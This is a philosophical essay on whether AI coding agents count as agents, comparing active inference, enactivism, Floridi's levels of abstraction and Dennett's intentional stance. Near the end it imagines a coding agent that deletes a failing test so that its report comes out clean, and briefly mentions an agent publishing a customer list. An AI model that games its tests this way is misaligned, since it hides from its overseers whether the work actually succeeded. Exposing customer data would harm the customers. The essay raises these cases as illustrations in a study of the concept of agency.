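The difference in stakes is central to *Generating meaning* (2024), in which Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, compare generative AI with living organisms. They accept that both rely on generative models, but argue that the two acquire and use them in fundamentally different ways. A language model learns from text that others have produced, whereas an organism learns by acting and predicting what it will sense as a result, so it keeps testing its model against the world. For example, someone who reads carpentry books can acquire an excellent model of what carpenters write, but an apprentice also learns by building a chair and finding that it wobbles.

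The argument combines two claims. The first is that intervening on the world gives a model a better foundation than observing it does. The second is that an organism's model is tied from the start to keeping its body alive, which gives the organism a sense that things matter. A system could have one of these advantages without the other. A laboratory robot that ran experiments but never needed to maintain itself would learn by intervening, yet its results would not matter to it in this sense.

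In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston develop the second claim. Organisms learn what matters to them by sensing the condition of their own bodies, so their models contain values as well as facts. For them, agency consists in the action being *mine*. They also go further than the earlier article in describing current generative AI, which they say is trained almost entirely by passive methods and has no intentions.

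That description fits a model that has only learned to predict text. It fits less well once developers have trained the model by reinforcement on coding tasks, where its outputs determine what it sees next. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston accept that a system without a physical body could learn interactively, such as a digital sports coach that finds out which advice improves an athlete's performance. They also concede that, with enough varied data, a passive learner might arrive at the same internal representations as an active one, although they think human-generated data could limit what it can discover. The first claim therefore describes a difference of degree that engineers can reduce, while the claim about bodily regulation is harder for them to address.

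### How far tools have closed the loop

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) reply to Pezzulo and colleagues that language models already fit the active-inference scheme, except that the loop between acting and perceiving the results is loose. Training reduces the error in a language model's predictions, as perception does for an organism. The model's outputs are actions because people carry out the plans it writes and publish its text on the web. But the effects of these actions reach the model, if at all, only when developers train a successor on newer text, about a year later.

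The loose loop also limits what the model can learn about its own situation. Kulveit and colleagues ask readers to imagine sensing nothing but overheard conversations, which switch every few minutes to other speakers in another place and year. A listener who heard a woman draw her sword and threaten heretics could not tell whether this was history, a fantasy tale or a video game. A language model in training is in this position, so Kulveit and colleagues are not surprised that it sometimes presents fiction as fact. A person connected to dozens of security cameras would have a similar problem, but she could find out which figure on the screens was her by waving a hand.

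Coding agents can now do something much like waving. If the sales-tax agent doesn't know which of two copies of the shop's code the tests use, it can make one copy print an unusual word, run the tests and see whether the word appears. This is also an example of information gain, since printing the word does nothing to correct the tax. Within a task, tools have closed most of the gap that Kulveit and colleagues described, because the results of an action come back in seconds and influence the next one.

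Between tasks, much of the gap remains. Kulveit and colleagues were already aware of web search, learning from context and training environments in which a model's actions affect its reward. They counted these as minimal versions of the loop, because what a model did after its release still didn't feed back into its training. They set out three ways in which this could change, in order of increasing tightness:

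1. A model's published output ends up in the training data of its successor.
2. Developers use records of conversations to train later versions of the same model.
3. The model updates its weights continuously as people respond to it.

A coding agent with fixed weights does none of this by itself, even if it keeps notes between sessions.

In active inference, perception and action both reduce prediction error. When the coding agent runs the tests before changing anything, it may well predict that they will fail. They do fail, so there is hardly any prediction error to drive action, yet the agent starts editing. To describe this as active inference, we have to credit the agent with a standing expectation that the tests will pass, like the lizard's expectation of warmth. A forum post, *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, distinguishes active inference as a design for intelligent systems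 from active inference as a theory of what agents do. The coding agent's designers didn't build it to calculate expected free energy, so at most the theory applies to it.

Kulveit and colleagues also expected that, as the loop tightens, models would start changing the world to match their own predictions, without anyone trying to make them more agent-like. For instance, a chatbot might steer its users towards replies that are easy to predict. Coding agents are poor evidence for this because their developers deliberately rewarded them for completing tasks. A better test would be to tighten the loop for a model trained only to predict, and see whether it starts to make its inputs more predictable.

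### Pendulums and planners

The free-energy principle applies to many things that nobody would call agents. If two pendulums hang from the same beam, each moves the beam slightly as it swings, which affects the other, and they may eventually swing in time. The motion of one then carries information about the motion of the other, so a mathematician can describe each pendulum as inferring what the other is doing and minimising free energy. The same kind of description applies to the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that rise as a steam engine speeds up and partly close its steam valve. If minimising free energy were enough for agency, the pendulums and the governor would be agents.

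*The Problem of Meaning* responds by distinguishing "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. Mere active inference is only a way of describing how two coupled things come to match. It applies to pendulums and governors, which can't change how they relate to their surroundings. A system does adaptive active inference if it chooses among possible courses of action by their expected free energy. The paper's example is a simulation by Tschantz and colleagues of a bacterium in a chemical gradient. The bacterium tumbles as long as it learns enough about the effects of its actions by doing so, then switches to running when it expects running to bring more food. It uses changes in its own free energy as a signal of how well it is doing.

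The distinction excludes pendulums and thermostats, but it doesn't separate organisms from all machines. The planner with two learned tables also selects a course of action by its predicted outcome. So does the chess program, although the information term matters little there because the whole board is always visible. Even the simulated bacterium is a computer program that cannot starve. The distinction picks out roughly model-based control with some curiosity added, which is a respectable condition for agency that many machines can meet.

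*The Problem of Meaning* accepts that an agent in the full sense needs more than this. Its values must come from a pattern of activity that keeps itself going, which in a robot might be a set of habits instead of a metabolism. Drinking coffee every morning is such a habit, since each repetition strengthens the routine that produces the next. The paper argues that active inference could describe this kind of organisation mathematically, but admits that nobody had yet built the models.

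### Systems that have to rebuild themselves

Nave (2022), in *Every body’s gotta eat*, argues that such models would miss what is special about organisms. The free-energy principle treats staying alive as keeping certain variables within bounds, and restates this as keeping surprise low. But "pendulums and people alike" can be stable in that way, so the principle doesn't distinguish a mechanism that returns to its set point from a being that produces itself. Nave thinks its defenders must either treat talk of goals as only a useful description, or accept "mathematically-motivated animism" and attribute goals to pendulums.

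The distinction between mere and adaptive active inference seems to avoid the problem by limiting goals to systems that select their actions, but it doesn't answer a further objection from Nave. To apply the mathematics, a modeller must first specify the system's variables and the rules that govern them. That is reasonable for a governor, whose parts stay the same while it runs, but an organism constantly replaces its materials and can develop ways of behaving that nobody could have listed beforehand. In a later book, *A Drive to Survive*, Nave disputes the principle's central idea that surviving means maintaining the same most likely pattern of activity.

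Metamorphosis illustrates the problem. A caterpillar's expected states include crawling and chewing leaves, and by that standard a butterfly's state is highly surprising. A modeller can add wings and nectar to the expected states, but only because people have already seen caterpillars turn into butterflies. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, go further and argue that living systems need some disorganisation to reorganise in ways nobody could specify in advance.

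Nave proposes instead that an organism consists of structures that constrain the flow of energy and matter and depend on one another for their upkeep. For example, a cell's membrane keeps its chemicals together, and reactions among those chemicals repair the membrane. If the activity stops, the structures fall apart and do not come back. A thermostat, however, can be switched off for years and still work when it is turned back on, and a copy of the coding agent's weights can be stored for years and then run. Nave argues that only a system that would disintegrate without its own activity can have its own existence as its goal.

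Defenders of the synthesis have so far only outlined an answer. *The Problem of Meaning* suggests treating each process in the organism as a small system with its own boundary and expected states. If each keeps its neighbours in the states they need, the whole maintains itself. On this reply, critics who object that real organisms break the model's assumptions forget that every model simplifies. In a chapter of *Tools for Thought* written with Michael Kirchhoff, van Es (2021) tried to work this out and found that the mathematics could capture how a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, but not precariousness, the feature that matters most to Nave.

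Nave argues persuasively that being alive involves more than minimising surprise. Whether the argument also counts against machine agency depends on the premise that a system can have goals only if its own existence is its goal. A defender of the representational view rejects that premise. Someone who accepts passing the tests as a goal in its own right can agree with Nave about organisms and still regard the coding agent as an agent.

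### Whose model is it?

Bruineberg describes one reading on which a theory about generative models is a theory about representations. This reading follows the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz in treating perception as unconscious inference, in which the brain forms hypotheses about the hidden causes of its input. On this reading, the lizard has an internal state that stands for the rock being in the sun, and that state is wrong if the rock is in the shade.

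Friston himself often describes the model differently. *The Problem of Meaning* reports his proposal that a living system *is* a model of its environment rather than having one. A fish's body and habits fit life in water so well that someone could learn much about water by studying the fish. This fit need not involve any internal state that the fish uses because of what that state represents. *A tale of two densities* argues that writers on the subject have misread the role of generative models, mainly because they confuse active inference with related theories that focus on the brain.

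Van Es thinks scientists confuse a generative model they use to describe an animal with a model the animal uses. Showing that the animal uses the model requires a separate argument, just as showing that a planet solves equations would require more than an equation for its orbit. Van Es concludes that the free-energy principle is a tool for scientists, which leaves open whether the animal represents anything. *The Problem of Meaning* rejects this instrumentalism and takes the organisation it describes to be a real property of agents.

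In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston remarks that predictive coding, the scheme in which prediction errors pass between levels of the brain, follows from the free-energy principle if one adds three standard simplifying approximations from physics. So without evidence about the brain, evidence that an animal's behaviour minimises free energy would not show that its brain calculates prediction errors.

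The answer may differ between organisms. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, in *Neural representation in active inference*, propose a range of generative models, from those that only predict the outcomes of actions to those that explicitly reconstruct the environment. A bacterium could get by with the simpler kind, and perhaps with nothing that deserves to be called a representation, while a person planning a route through a familiar city probably needs something closer to a map.

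The question is easier to answer for some machines than for animals. A program written to carry out active inference stores its estimate that the rock is sunny as a number. If someone changes only that number, from 0.8 to 0.1, the program stays where it is instead of moving. The number can be wrong about the rock, and the program uses it because of what it stands for, so by the usual criteria it is a representation. A language model also literally predicts the next token, but it's less clear that a coding agent built on one has a model of itself acting on the code. To find out, researchers would need to find a state that predicts what the tests will return after a particular edit, then alter that state and see whether the agent makes a different edit.

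## The enactivist view: without a self to maintain there is only adaptive capability

Suppose researchers found such a state in the coding agent, and altering it changed the agent's edit. An enactivist could accept this result and still deny that the agent acts, because nothing is at stake for it when the tests fail. Enactivists hold that a system acts only if it has a self to maintain. On their view, even a bacterium has such a self, so it doesn't require a sense of identity. A system without a self may adapt its outputs very cleverly, but those outputs serve someone else's purposes.

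### How sugar becomes food

The account begins with autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing produces its own parts. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes it in a single cell. Metabolism makes proteins and fats, which assemble into working structures, including the cell's membrane and the transporters that carry substances across it. The proteins and fats fold and assemble properly only if the cell's chemistry stays within narrow limits. The transporters keep it within those limits by letting in nutrients and removing waste, and metabolism depends on this regulation. Each process supplies something another one needs, so together they keep the cell going. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't build the wick that guides the burning. Jaeger therefore counts flames and hurricanes as self-organising but not self-producing.

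A cell's parts decay, so it has to keep producing them or cease to exist. Nave's criticism of the free-energy principle depended on this property, called precariousness.

Precariousness alone gives only two outcomes, since a cell either continues or falls apart. To explain how things can go better or worse for an organism that is still alive, Ezequiel Di Paolo added the idea of adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its survival. For example, as sugar becomes scarcer along a bacterium's path, the bacterium tumbles more often, which makes it likely to change direction long before it would starve.

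An organism that regulates itself in this way lives among things that are good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism that can digest it, such as a bacterium. The bacterium doesn't have to think about sugar to benefit from it. Enactivists use the term sense-making for the way an organism's needs give its surroundings significance.

Something similar can happen in behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that her own actions sustain. A philosopher struggles over a sentence because she cares about it as a philosopher, not because she needs to stay alive, and struggling over sentences is part of what keeps her a philosopher. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces agency from self-sustaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

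### Three conditions applied to three systems

In their 2009 paper, Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a definition. An agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. It has to meet three conditions:

1. **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity.
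2. **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its exchanges with its surroundings, and doesn't merely take part in them.
3. **Normativity:** the system regulates these exchanges by norms, or standards of success and failure. In the version that Barandiaran and Almendros apply to language models, the norms must arise from what the system needs in order to keep going.

Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the second condition, which is the least obvious, with the example of a nurse caring for a hospital patient. The nurse's work serves the patient's own norms and involves the patient's body throughout, but it isn't the patient's action.

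The bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the membrane that separates it from the water around it. Its metabolism also makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals poisonous. When it swims towards sugar, it changes its own relation to its surroundings in line with what its metabolism needs.

The thermostat clearly fails on individuality, because a factory made it and switching the heating on doesn't repair its parts. It also fails on normativity, because the householder chose the temperature. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue that a thermostat gets its function from a user or designer, whereas a part of an organism has a function because it helps to maintain the organism it depends on. The thermostat does start the heating, which looks like a small amount of interactional asymmetry, but enactivists don't treat the switching as something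 it does for itself, because the standard isn't its own.

The coding agent is more complicated. On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that people create and maintain a language model, and its outputs play no part in keeping it in existence. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the system, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is calculating. A defender of the representational view might choose the running session. This doesn't help for an enactivist, because the defender has then drawn the session's boundary, whereas a bacterium draws its own.

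The norm for a model's performance comes from its developers, who chose the measure of error that training reduces, and the model doesn't degrade if it performs badly. Barandiaran and Almendros see a sign of this in how models handle their mistakes. A model can often find an error in its earlier answer if someone asks it to check, but otherwise it continues without correcting the error.

This combines two questions that Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*: whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standards it uses are its own. Under supervised learning, a system can't evaluate its own behaviour and has no standards of its own. A controller such as the thermostat tracks how far it is from a target. Under reinforcement learning, a system can also learn whether a whole course of behaviour was good, given its results. But in all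 these cases someone else has set the target or the reward. A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning therefore comes much closer to evaluating its own behaviour than to having its own standards.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models partly meet the criterion of interactional asymmetry. A prompt sets the model going, and they compare what follows to something rolling downhill. But because the model's output also becomes its input, a model with the right additions can change the landscape it rolls through.

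### What the tools add

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that, on a representational theory, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. If agency consists in drawing the right inferences from representations of the world, such as concluding from a rainy forecast that someone should take an umbrella, these models easily qualify. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the theory because it doesn't distinguish actions from other outputs, not because the models perform poorly.

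Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. Engineers give models similar help by adding external memory, having the model write a plan before following it, asking it to criticise its own output, connecting it to tools, and letting several models check one another's work. With such additions, Barandiaran and Almendros say, a model may already qualify as an "autonomous agent" if the phrase only means an automatic system that completes a series of tasks efficiently.

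At the time they wrote, such systems often let errors accumulate. A model could follow a cake recipe with 98 per cent accuracy and still leave a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. But fixing this would not make the system an agent in their sense, because it might bake cakes reliably and still have no norms of its own. The comparison with Shelby supports them, since he remains an agent despite his amnesia, so the difference between him and the model can't simply be memory.

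*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) repeats the verdict for systems that search the web, take notes and remember their users, and also discusses agents that manage a calendar or look for a computer monitor to buy. The paper shows that the position is still held now that such systems exist, but it isn't independent support, because it relies on the earlier analysis and shares an author with it.

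### An automaton that works through people

Barandiaran and Almendros also distinguish operations from actions. An operation is a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to an end, whereas an action gets its purpose from the agent performing it. A person and a machine can both correct a tax rate, but for the machine this is an operation. They describe language models as automata, which can complete long sequences of operations without supervision but cannot set their own norms.

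Such a model behaves in ways that look purposeful because it learned from texts written by people with purposes. Barandiaran and Almendros call this behaviour "purpose-structured", and also "purpose-bounded" because further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. On this account, the coding agent tests, edits and tests again because programmers work that way and because developers rewarded it for results that programmers want.

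In conversation, the user supplies much of what a chatbot lacks. People can argue with an absent friend by imagining the replies, and Barandiaran and Almendros think people still do some of this imagining when a chatbot writes the replies. Cuffari and colleagues point out that a friend who heard about the same problem for the eleventh time might get tired or start to worry. A chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely. Only the user has a stake in the conversation, so the work of making sense of it falls to the user.

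Someone writing without assistance gets carried along by her text, then steps back and revises it. Unlike a notebook, which only stores her thoughts, a language model that suggests the next words as she types can complete a thought before she has quite formed it, and she may accept the words as her own. Barandiaran and Almendros call this midtended agency, because the intention forms partly in her head and partly in the exchange with the machine.

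Midtended agency plausibly describes a programmer who accepts suggestions line by line. It fits less well when the programmer assigns a task to a coding agent and returns hours later to find forty changed files. Cuffari and colleagues distinguish these cases as "doing-with" a language model and having it do something for the user. In the second case, the programmer's intention explains why the work was done, but it may not explain why the agent changed one file instead of another. An enactivist can still deny that these choices were actions, but can't do so by arguing that the programmer made them.

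### Problems that someone else has defined

Jaeger offers another reason to think algorithms only mimic agency. He says algorithms operate in a small world and organisms live in a large one, terms he borrows from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem comes with a starting point, a target and a set of possible steps between them, as in chess. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so an organism has to work out what the problem is before it can solve it.

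Jaeger argues that no general procedure can determine what is relevant, because the attempt would lead to a regress. Searching for a solution requires first identifying the relevant features of the world, which would take another search with the same requirement. An organism escapes the regress because its needs make some things matter. The problem never arises for an algorithm, because people have already put its data into a suitable format and given it a target. It can therefore produce the results that agents produce without first discovering what matters.

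This is less convincing for the coding agent than for a chess program. The agent is told only that the web shop's customers are paying the wrong tax. The fault might be in the tax rate, the rounding or the way the shop reads addresses, and the agent has to find out which of these is relevant. Jaeger could reply that the underlying problem is still well-defined, because the model only assigns probabilities to a fixed set of tokens. But a low-level description of a bacterium would also include only molecules and reactions. Jaeger denies that the two cases are alike, citing arguments by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others that no algorithm can capture everything an organism might do. If those arguments fail, a simple low-level description doesn't show that a system lives in a small world.

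Natural selection also helped define the bacterium's problem. Jaeger himself says that the bacterium distinguishes food from poison through evolved mechanisms, so selection determined what would be relevant to it. The remaining difference is that the bacterium dies if it confuses the two. That is a difference in precariousness, so the argument about small worlds adds little for anyone who doesn't already accept the argument from self-production.

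Jaeger also contrasts how organisms and computers are built. In a cell, genes carry the instructions for making enzymes, and enzymes are needed to read and copy the genes, so nobody could separate the cell's software from its hardware. Engineers design computers to keep the two apart so that one machine can run many programs. Even a robot's software acts only through sensors and motors that someone else provided, while an organism grows its own. For these reasons, he expects artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come out of a biological laboratory. Organisms do differ from coding agents in this way, but it is unclear why a system must have grown its own tools to act with them, since people act with tools they didn't make.

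### Acting without representing anything

Enactivists can accept everything so far without denying that animals have representations. Jaeger says that even bacteria have predictive models in a broad sense, though these need not represent anything. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that someone who favours representations could describe a person's mesh of habits as a network of beliefs.

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin take a more radical position, arguing that basic minds, including those of animals and of people absorbed in many skilled activities, have no content, meaning that none of their states is true or false of anything. They belong to a different branch of enactivism from the one that starts with self-production. They named that other branch "autopoietic enactivism", a label that Di Paolo and Thompson consider potentially misleading.

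Hutto and Myin begin with the kind of information that tree rings carry about a tree's age. The rings aren't true or false, and Hutto and Myin think the same holds for states of the nervous system that vary with things in the world. Many philosophers try to get from information to content by adding a biological function, as in the case of the frog and the flies. Hutto and Myin reply that we can use natural selection to explain why a frog snaps at flies without supposing that anything in the frog represents them as flies. In their view, the frog's response is directed at flies but has no content. They think content appears only with public practices, above all language, in which people hold one another to standards of accuracy.

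If enactivists are right, animals can pursue food and avoid danger without representing either, so representation cannot be the source of their agency. This undermines a natural argument for machine agency, that animals act because they represent goals, so a coding agent with similar representations must act too. The coding agent might still act, however, because representation could be sufficient for agency in a machine even if animals don't need it.

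Lacking representations isn't evidence of agency either. Rafiee and Sutton mention Pengi, a program from 1987 that behaved competently by closely linking perception and action, without an explicit internal model of its world. If skilled engagement without a model were enough for agency, Pengi would qualify more clearly than many later systems. Autopoietic enactivists can deny that Pengi is an agent because it doesn't maintain itself, but that reason doesn't depend on whether it represents anything.

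The radical claim is also open to the argument from error. Hutto and Myin have to explain the dog's search for the missing bone by its past dealings with bones and places, without appealing to a false representation. That may work for a simple habit, but it is harder when an animal combines what it learned on different occasions to find a route it has never taken.

Language models are a peculiar case for this theory because they learn from the written products of the practices that Hutto and Myin regard as the source of content, but have no underlying basic mind. A defender of the theory would have to decide whether a coding agent takes part in these practices when it corrects a false statement about the tax rate, or only reproduces the traces that human participants have left.

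### Must an agent produce itself?

The first agents on Earth were presumably self-producing organisms. Barandiaran and Almendros give this as one reason to take agency seriously, since minds arose in nature from the evolution of agency and not from playing chess. But how agency arose doesn't determine what every later agent must be like. For most of history only living things could calculate, but now pocket calculators can too. Jaeger would question this example, because he thinks the purpose of a calculation belongs to the person who does it or has a machine do it.

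Enactivists have a better reply, which is to ask where else a system's norms could come from. Butlin's answer is learning from reward, but a coding agent's developers chose its reward. A critic can object that natural selection set the bacterium's norms, just as it set the lizard's expectation of warmth. The enactivist can reply that where a norm came from matters less than the force it has now, and that only the bacterium has its own existence at stake. This reply explains why success matters to the bacterium itself, but not why a system couldn't act towards a goal that doesn't matter to it.

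The account also seems to conflate being alive with acting. A healing cut helps maintain a person's body, but healing isn't something she does. A hunger striker does act, but against her body's needs. Enactivists can answer the first case by pointing out that healing doesn't regulate the injured person's exchanges with her surroundings. López-Díaz and Gershenson go further and separate autonomy from agency. They hold that a system can maintain itself without being an agent, because an agent must also adjust its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.

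The hunger striker is harder to explain. Jaeger suggests that most self-sacrifice in nature benefits offspring or other relatives, and treats human suicide as a curious exception. The idea of a self-sustaining mesh of habits explains the striker more convincingly, since refusing food may preserve the striker's identity as someone committed to a cause. But if habits can give rise to norms that conflict with the body's needs, then metabolism isn't the direct source of every norm, even if every known creature with such habits also has a metabolism.

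Enactivists disagree about whether an artificial system could be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues stated in 2009 that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms, and Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of a genuinely digital agency. Jaeger thinks that nothing running on a conventional computer could be an agent.

López-Díaz and Gershenson see two opposite dangers. Treating agency as an irreducible feature of life risks "descriptive vitalism", in which the word names what living things do without explaining it. But if agency only means returning to a preferred state, then flames, hurricanes and thermostats have it too. They place the 2009 account in this second group, which seems unfair in the case of the thermostat, because a thermostat's norms come from its user. The flame is a better test because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, so it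 helps to sustain itself. The 2009 definition excludes the flame only if it does not adaptively regulate this process.

If self-maintenance doesn't have to be biological, we need to know what a machine would be maintaining. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether it would be the battery, the hardware or learned competence. A coding agent normally doesn't help maintain its power supply or hardware. Its competence lies mainly in weights that stay fixed while it works, so neither success nor failure at a task changes them. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) similarly classes persistent personal agents as lacking both embodiment and precariousness, but treats these as conditions engineers can build into a machine.

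### Memory, reasoning and the missing internal state

One part of the case against language models has become less convincing. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model has no internal state because its only working memory is its context. They suggest testing this by asking a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. If the chatbot writes nothing down, it has nowhere to keep the number from one reply to the next.

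A system that writes out long reasoning before it answers can record a number in reasoning that the user doesn't see, and use it later as long as that text remains in its context. A coding agent can also save notes in a file and read them the next day. An enactivist may say that these are external records, like Shelby's photographs. They are external to the model's weights, but the agent consists of the model together with the program that runs it and the files it keeps. Whether the notes count as internal depends on where the system ends, which Barandiaran and Almendros found hard to determine.

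Barandiaran and Almendros's remark about mistakes needs a similar qualification. After an error message, the coding agent tries something else without waiting for a person to point out the problem. They note that developers now often build planning and self-evaluation into reasoning models. They could still reply that the error message works as another prompt, and that a programmer set the standard for what counts as an error. The first point is weak, because animals also often notice their mistakes only when the world responds unexpectedly. The second is stronger, but it concerns where the agent's norms came from, not whether the agent has an internal state.

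Memory and reasoning therefore make the coding agent less reactive without giving it individuality or norms of its own. After a year of work, its notes might cover hundreds of tasks, while a swimming bacterium compares the current sugar level only with the level a few seconds earlier. Enactivists would still count only the bacterium as an agent, because its brief memory helps keep it alive.

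## The view that AI is a new kind of agency

Unlike the enactivists, Luciano Floridi holds that AI systems are agents, though he thinks they lack intelligence. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that language models produce text that is often indistinguishable from a person's without understanding any of it. Floridi thinks engineers have built systems that can do clever things without being clever, which people had assumed was impossible. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of one of his lectures, calls the result "a radically new kind of agency".

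Barandiaran and Almendros take nearly the opposite view. They accept that these systems achieve results like those that require high intelligence in humans, but deny that the systems are agents. They criticize Floridi for assuming agency without arguing for it.

Floridi argued that AI lacks intelligence partly by pointing to language models' mistakes. One model, for example, failed to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. He accepted that the models restructure what they have learned rather than merely parroting their training texts, but he considered them too brittle to be intelligent. This evidence is weaker now. Barandiaran and Almendros report that leading systems match or surpass human accuracy on many tests of reasoning and common sense, though they still fail unpredictably in places. Floridi could reply that a right answer doesn't prove understanding. But if performance is irrelevant,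 the mistake about Laura was also weak evidence that the model lacked intelligence.

He has a better argument, based on what he calls enveloping. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his book explains the idea with a dishwasher, which can clean plates without doing what a person does at the sink because it works inside a box built to suit it. The coding agent has a similar advantage, since the web shop's code is already text and the tests give results that a program can read. Enveloping shows how a system could succeed with little understanding, but not that the system has none, since people also arrange their surroundings to make things easier, for instance with road signs.

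By 2025 Floridi had made the thesis part of a broader one, that agency is multiply realisable, meaning that things of very different make-up can have it, as a clock can keep time with a spring or a quartz crystal. He distinguishes natural, biological, social and artificial forms of agency. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), he uses the terms "Artificial Agency" and "Artificial Social Agency" to set AI apart from the purposefulness of organisms, the determinism of machines and the intentions of people.

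### Three criteria and a choice of what to observe

The older account behind this comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They wanted to discuss whether software can do good or evil without first settling whether it has a mind. They proposed three criteria for being an agent:

1. **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
2. **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
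3. **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A system meets or fails these criteria only at a given level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer has chosen to record. This matters most for adaptability. Suppose a learning system has state $s$, receives stimulus $x$, and follows a rule $f$ that depends on its weights $w$. Learning changes the weights by a rule of its own, $g$:

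$$s_{t+1} = f_{w_t}(s_t, x_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = g(w_t, s_t, x_t)$$

Whether a system seems adaptable depends on which variables an observer records. Someone who records only $s$ and $x$ sees the system respond differently to the same situation on Monday and on Friday, and concludes that its rule has changed. A second observer of the same system who also records $w$ sees a larger state, $(s, w)$, that always changes by the same fixed rule, so she doesn't consider the system adaptable.

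The coding agent's weights stay fixed while it works, but the same thing happens with its context. Someone who sees only its commands and the error messages will notice that it responds to a repeated error in a new way. If she can also read the context, she will find one unchanging rule that turns contexts into probabilities for the next token. The same is true of the bacterium's brief memory of earlier sugar levels. Floridi and Sanders accept that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises them for this, describing their moral agents as essentially systems viewed through a particular level.

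The criteria are also permissive. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that the tentacles of an octopus meet all three but still aren't agents, and it prefers to regard AI systems as scaffolds for people's activities. The criteria may be so permissive partly because they don't mention goals, an omission that *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out.

This account changes the contrast between agency and "only adaptive capability." An enactivist would say a system has only adaptive capability if it adjusts well but has no self to maintain. Floridi and Sanders treat adaptability as one ingredient of agency, so a system has only adaptive capability if it lacks interactivity or autonomy. An example might be a spam filter that revises its rules as users mark messages but does nothing until a message arrives. The coding agent has all three properties at the level where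 most users encounter it, since it keeps working without further instructions. An enactivist could agree with Floridi and Sanders about everything the coding agent does and still deny that it is an agent.

Their sense of the word is useful. They treat morality as a threshold on what an observer records, and an agent is evil if any of its actions violates the threshold. If the threshold is that customer data stay private, a coding agent that publishes the customer list has done evil, even though someone else may be responsible for it. But that judgment doesn't tell us whether the agent published the list to achieve anything.

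### If prediction is enough

Dennett's account puts goals at the centre. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it works as its maker intended, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as rational, ask what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to do whatever would get it what it wants.

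The intentional stance lets us predict the coding agent's behavior well. If the agent wants the tests to pass and believes the fault is in the rounding, it will probably open the file that does the rounding. The design stance helps little here, because knowing how the surrounding program carries out commands doesn't tell us which file the agent will open next. According to Dennett's instrumentalism, predictive success of this kind is enough for a system to have beliefs and goals. Researchers have since used this idea to build a measure of goal-directedness.

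This is why it matters much less whether a system is "really" an agent. Suppose we know that the stance predicts the coding agent's edits within a task, but not what the agent will say about its own preferences from one conversation to the next. Asking whether it is really an agent would then be like asking whether a room at 19°C is really warm. Agency would be a matter of degree, with the thermostat near the bottom of the scale.

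Dennett didn't think the ascriptions were arbitrary. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would miss that many different movements would have counted as the same order to buy shares. That pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it to make predictions.

A realist will answer that two systems can fit the same prediction for different reasons. Suppose two coding agents have passed every test so far. The state that guides the first agent's edits tracks whether customers pay the right tax, while the second agent's tracks only whether the test report is clean. Until now, we could predict both equally well by assuming that they want the shop to work. Then someone lets them edit the tests, and only the second agent deletes the test that fails. The realist says they acted differently because their goals already differed. Dennett can reply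 that the intentional stance would have distinguished them if we had considered enough hypothetical situations. That seems right, but we would still have to find out what each agent would do in those situations, and one way is to look inside the agents.

The debate about whether companies are agents shows how close the two positions can be. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports the philosopher Christian List's definition of an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. List is a realist about the agency of firms and courts because he thinks social science could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. Dennett could accept that argument almost unchanged, but Manuel Velasquez could not because, as Fourie recounts, he holds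 that only individual people have the conscious minds that intrinsic intentions require, and that groups are merely treated as if they had such intentions.

### A new kind, or an old kind in new material?

Multiple realisability doesn't by itself support the claim that AI is a *new* kind of agency. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since spring clocks and quartz clocks have different mechanisms but both tell the time. To show that artificial agency is distinct, Floridi needs to identify differences that matter to how it works.

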